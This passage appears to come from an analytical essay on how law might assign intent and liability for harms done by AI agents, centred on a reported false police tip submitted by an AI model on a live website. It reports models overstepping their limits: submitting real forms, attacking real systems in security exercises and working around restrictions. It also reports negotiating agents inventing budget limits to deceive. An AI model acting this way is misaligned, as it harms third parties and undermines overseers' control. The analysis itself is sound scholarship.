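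Proving the causal link would be harder. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that the Act covers harms that build up over time but is unlikely to prevent those that come from long, seemingly insignificant conversations with chatbots. One evening of recommended videos is just as hard to single out as the cause of harm. A causal link can be established, however, and the same paper cites a British coroner's finding that recommended posts about self-harm contributed to a teenager's death.

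If compulsion is only a by-product of gripping shows, the company has a better argument that its system uses no manipulative technique. It could also argue that any manipulation was incidental, but that exception depends on the precautions it took, so the company's conduct matters more than the system's intentions. A company that could have matched people's tastes without losing any watch time would struggle to show that its precautions were appropriate.

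## AI agents acting on real websites: what they foresaw and who answers

On July 18, 2026, an AI model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic had assigned the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. On a police website that lists unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published a report two days later on this and other unintended actions by its models.

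The harm was apparently small. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a news report that the tip did not seem to divert police resources. But the case tests the definitions well, because an agent doing a routine job caused harm that probably nobody was aiming at.

The tip was unintended in the sense that Anthropic did not intend it. The model may still have intended it, just as a clerk sent out for stamps may intend to steal them without the employer intending it. Conversely, a swindler could intend a fraud that the model does not, by having it fill in hundreds of forms without telling it what they are for.

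Suppose the model only wanted to complete the task of filling in a police tip form. It intended to submit the form, because it would have had no reason to do so if the form had been certain to go in anyway. If it needed a false claim to complete the form, it intended that claim too, as a means. It did not intend to waste a detective's afternoon on a false lead, because it would still have submitted the form if the afternoon had been certain to be wasted anyway. It also did not need anyone to believe the tip. By the counterfactual test, then, it told the police something false without intending to deceive them.

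Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". The table includes an effect of that kind.

| Possible effect | Likely classification | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The police receive the form | Intended | Whether the model stops before submitting if a completed draft is enough |
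| The form contains a false claim | Intended as a means | Whether the model leaves the box blank, or writes "test", if the form allows it |
| A detective spends time on the tip | Side effect, foreseen or not | What the model believed about who reads the tips |
| The victim's relatives get false hope | Side effect, probably not foreseen | Any sign that the model thought about relatives |

These classifications compare submitting the form with leaving it alone. But the model invented its own task, so it could have counted the murders on the page instead. If counting them would have served equally well, the test implies that the model intended nothing, not even the submission. The test gave the same result for the recommender whose harmless policy performed just as well.

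### Showing what an agent foresaw

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is the obvious place to look for foresight. If the model had written that detectives would read the tip, that would be strong evidence that it foresaw this. The lack of such a statement would be much weaker evidence that it didn't, because written reasoning can leave out things that influence a model.

A model's explicit statements can mislead too, as in the security exercises in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. A model that mentioned a simulation may just have been repeating those instructions.

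Even a sincere statement may show too little foresight for a particular legal category. In the transcripts Anthropic edited, the model acknowledged that harm was possible and attacked anyway. This is decent evidence of recklessness, or of whatever corresponds to it in a model, but not of oblique intent, which requires foreseeing the harm as virtually certain.

Investigators could also return the model to the point just before it submitted the form and ask it what would happen next. If it predicted that a detective would read the tip, it evidently had the knowledge needed to foresee that. But the question itself might have prompted the prediction. People can often predict a consequence when asked about it, even if they never thought of it at the time.

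It would be better for agents to record a forecast before any action they can't undo. It would be made before anyone knew about a harm, and it could include a probability to compare with the certainty threshold. An agent might still learn to make reassuring forecasts, particularly if its developer penalized it for predicting harm, so someone would have to check the forecasts against what happened.

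Model-free agents have no forecasts to record because they learn which actions bring reward but not what those actions do. After training, such an agent looks up its action for each situation. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* compares this to fast, intuitive human thinking and argues that such agents can still have intentions. People also act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time. The paper suggests that we may be able to call the agent intentional only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it.

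Many of these agents have a value function, which estimates how much reward they can expect from a given situation onward. The paper proposes using this estimate to test what an agent is aiming at. If an outcome fails to occur and the estimate drops sharply, this suggests the agent was aiming at that outcome. An agent rewarded for completing forms would show no such drop if the police ignored its tip, so it presumably wasn't trying to get their attention.

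A value function does little to establish what an agent foresaw. It combines everything that might happen into one number, and a harm affects that number only if it affected the reward during training. If an agent never lost reward for wasting police time, its estimates will not reflect that harm, however often it happened. An investigator can find out what the training environment made predictable, but this is evidence about what the developer, rather than the agent, could have foreseen.

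Most language models, by contrast, have learned a great deal about the world, including what police do with tips, though they may also learn partly from rewards. The usual difficulty is finding out whether they used that knowledge.

### Reconstructing a collision

In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Filip Cano Córdoba and colleagues present a method for use after an incident. It examines only what an agent did and what else it could have done, which avoids the question of what the agent believed. The intention-quotient we applied to the bomb on the aircraft comes from this method. The method requires a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what follows.

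The investigators pick an outcome, such as hitting a pedestrian, and calculate three probabilities at each moment before the incident:

- *P*max is the probability of the outcome under the policy most likely to produce it.
- *P*min is the probability under the policy least likely to produce it.
- *P*agent is the probability under the agent's actual policy.

The scope of agency is *P*max − *P*min, and the intention-quotient is (*P*agent − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min). If *P*max is 0.9, *P*min is 0.5 and *P*agent is 0.8, the scope of agency is 0.4 and the quotient is 0.75. The investigators average the quotients over the whole sequence of events, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more control.

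In the main experiment, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a crosswalk, on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The researchers required a scope of agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They treated a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, because even a careful driver might have hit the pedestrian on that road.

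The method then varies the circumstances to test what the car would have done on a drier road, with a clear view, or with a more hesitant pedestrian. After 20 variations, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency had just reached the required level, which under the method is evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. The researchers had in fact programmed it to do so if it got the chance. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's thesis, also describes how they designed the two other drivers they tested.

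| Driver's design | Sequences examined | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits the pedestrian if possible | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

These results are encouraging, but the researchers built all three drivers themselves, and they acknowledge in the thesis that a proper validation would compare the method's results with human judgments. Varying the circumstances is the best part of the method, because the three drivers were almost impossible to tell apart in the original collision.

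The driver that ignores the pedestrian is the one most like an agent causing a foreseen side effect. The thesis suggests that a quotient in the middle of the range may indicate recklessness or negligence. But like the counterfactual test in the garage fire, the method can't distinguish indifference from ignorance, because a car that gives no weight to the pedestrians it detects would have the same quotient as one whose camera never detects them.

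The thesis accepts a similar limitation when a car misreads 30 km/h signs as 80. The car is trying to obey the limit, but this method makes it appear to speed on purpose in slow zones. Cano Córdoba replies that for other road users, the fault is equivalent to intentional speeding. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but it does little to show that the car meant to speed.

The method would give a very confident answer about the false tip. The model could have submitted the form or not, so its scope of agency was about 1, and since it submitted the form, its quotient for sending a false tip was also about 1. Changing the page layout or the murder in question would probably make no difference. To find out whether the model cared about reaching the police, investigators would have to return to the counterfactual test and offer it a way to complete the same task without reaching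 them.

The road model had about 120,000 situations, but nobody has a complete model of the web, so investigators would have to estimate the probabilities by rerunning the agent many times on copies of real sites.

### If nobody intended it

Many people will find these classifications much too lenient. By the counterfactual test, the model did not intend to waste police time or to deceive anyone, and Anthropic did not intend the tip. Anyone who takes "unintended" to mean "accidental" will conclude that nobody did anything wrong.

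The law can make this worse, because an agent could do something for Anthropic that would be a crime if an employee did it, without anyone having the knowledge that the crime requires. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits an offense by pretending to give the police information about a crime while knowing that he has none. A human employee who sent the same tip could not escape liability by saying he just wanted to finish filling in a form. But a court can't convict a model, and the people at Anthropic didn't know about the tip when the model sent it.

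Developers might also respond to this in unwelcome ways. An agent that gives no weight to a harm can't intend it, so a developer loses nothing by leaving the harm out of the agent's objective. An agent also can't obliquely intend a harm it didn't foresee, so a developer improves the agent's record by building it to predict as little as possible about the consequences of its actions.

The counterfactual test only identifies what an agent was trying to do, so this objection does not refute it. Agents must also answer for other effects, which is partly why the concepts of oblique intent and degree of blameworthiness exist. But the objection holds against any rule that makes liability depend entirely on intention or knowledge. It applies even more to the developer, who usually knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing.

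### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do, so rules that depend on intention might shield the use of AI from liability. They propose holding the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI to objective standards.

Some of these standards presume that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Others disregard intention and either require reasonable care or impose strict liability. Ayres and Balkin use the example of defamation. A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must prove actual malice, which a language model can't have. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging people from discussing public issues, and a program doesn't need that protection. Ayres and Balkin would treat a model that invents a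 damaging story more like a defective product than like a malicious journalist.

A duty of reasonable care fits the false tip well. A court could ask whether Anthropic should have used copies of websites, blocked the final submission or noticed the tip sooner. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which shows that at least one precaution was feasible. American courts, however, generally don't accept later precautions as proof of earlier negligence.

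Presuming intention is less attractive, because it would treat the father who throws his daughter from a burning attic as intending her injury. It also adds nothing to a duty of care, which can already make companies pay for foreseeable harm whether or not they intended it.

Reasonable care also leaves a gap, however, because intent sometimes defines the wrong itself, as *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* points out. Competition law often prohibits conduct, such as a price cut, that is intended to drive other companies out of business, but the same price cut may be legal if it is meant to attract customers. If we refuse to identify intent in an algorithm, we can't enforce such laws against companies that let algorithms set their prices.

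### Attributing the agent's intention to a person

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts treat some AI behavior as intentional without making AI systems legal persons. They regard intent in law as a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of someone's mental state. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and hold employers liable for what employees do at work. An AI agent's behavior could likewise count as the conduct of the people who deployed it.

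One proposal lists five factors for deciding when to treat a system's behavior as intentional: how much initiative the system takes, whether it persists toward a goal, whether its design induces people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. A system's behavior might count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

Gervais and Nay also report two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a server despite missing files, permission errors and other failures. It sometimes gave up, but in fifty trials it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a hundred software licenses and sometimes invented budget limits that weren't in their instructions. An invented limit helps only if the other side believes it, so by the counterfactual test these agents intended to deceive. The false tip differs in that it served its purpose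 whether or not anyone believed it.

The five factors would not pick up that contrast, because none of them concerns whether an agent was trying to produce the harm. The server experiment shows that an agent sticks to its task, which is good evidence that it intends to complete the task but no evidence about side effects. The opacity factor is a particularly awkward test of intention because it makes behavior more likely to count as intentional when nobody can explain it. It works better as a rule about who has to produce evidence, since the company that runs an opaque system is usually in the best position to test it.

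Their treatment of criminal law is more convincing. They reject the idea that machines can be guilty and ask whether the people who deployed a system consciously ignored a substantial risk. The more evidence there is about how agents behave, the harder it is for those people to claim ignorance. After October 2026, a company that deployed similar agents on live government forms would find it difficult to say it didn't know what might happen.

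All of this requires an identifiable person or company. Anthropic assigned the task in Philadelphia, so the false tip meets that requirement. But Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an abstract by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that earlier nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. AI agents sometimes have no such officeholder. Attribution would not help the police much if the tip had come from an agent that an unknown person had started on rented servers.

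### Evidence from the design

*Operational Agency* proposes another legal fiction for tracing culpability through systems that act independently but aren't legal persons. It uses evidence from the system's design and operation instead of a mind. For the false tip, that evidence would presumably include what Anthropic rewarded the model for, whether the model could predict the effects of submitting a form, and what safeguards it had.

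Examining a system's design has a clear advantage over reading transcripts. If a model submitted a live form, an investigator can establish that it had no way to check the form's status without reconstructing its reasoning at the time. But a design shows only what a system could have foreseen, which may differ from what it foresaw on a particular occasion. This approach could also penalize the wrong developers, because if the ability to predict harm counts as evidence of foresight, a company that gives its agent that ability creates evidence against itself. A court could avoid this by treating the lack of that ability as a failure of care in a system that acts on real websites.

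### Differences in danger

If every foreseeable harm counted as intended, neither the agent nor its developer could excuse one by calling it unintended. That would answer the complaint about leniency. But two agents can cause the same harm and be dangerous in very different ways, and such a broad definition would not distinguish between them.

If the police website had rejected the form, an agent that wanted to mislead detectives would have looked for a phone number or another way to reach them, while an agent that only wanted to complete a form would have moved on to a different webpage. Blocking the form therefore solves the problem only with the second agent. Gervais and Nay observe that tort law treats intentional conduct differently partly because it signals a different risk.

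Developers need the same distinction. Anthropic says that in the security exercises, the models kept to their assigned tasks, never tried to conceal evidence of what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. It uses "agentic misalignment" for a different problem, in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Attacking a real company is serious in either case. But clearer instructions and better isolation might well prevent attacks like those in the exercises, while a model with its own reasons for attacking might look for a way around both.

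It therefore seems best to base most liability on reasonable care, and to reserve the narrow meaning of intention for offenses that depend on purpose and for judging what an agent is likely to do next. Gervais and Nay would probably accept much of this, since they warn that stretching the mental element of crimes too far could undermine criminal law's credibility.

The difference in danger shrinks, however, when a safeguard blocks an agent's task, because an agent that is indifferent to a harm can be just as determined to get past the safeguard as one that wants the harm. In most of the cases in Anthropic's October report, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. If nothing had blocked the task, the agent would not have needed a workaround. The counterfactual test therefore correctly classifies getting past the restriction as intended, even if the agent did not intend the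 harm that the restriction was there to prevent.
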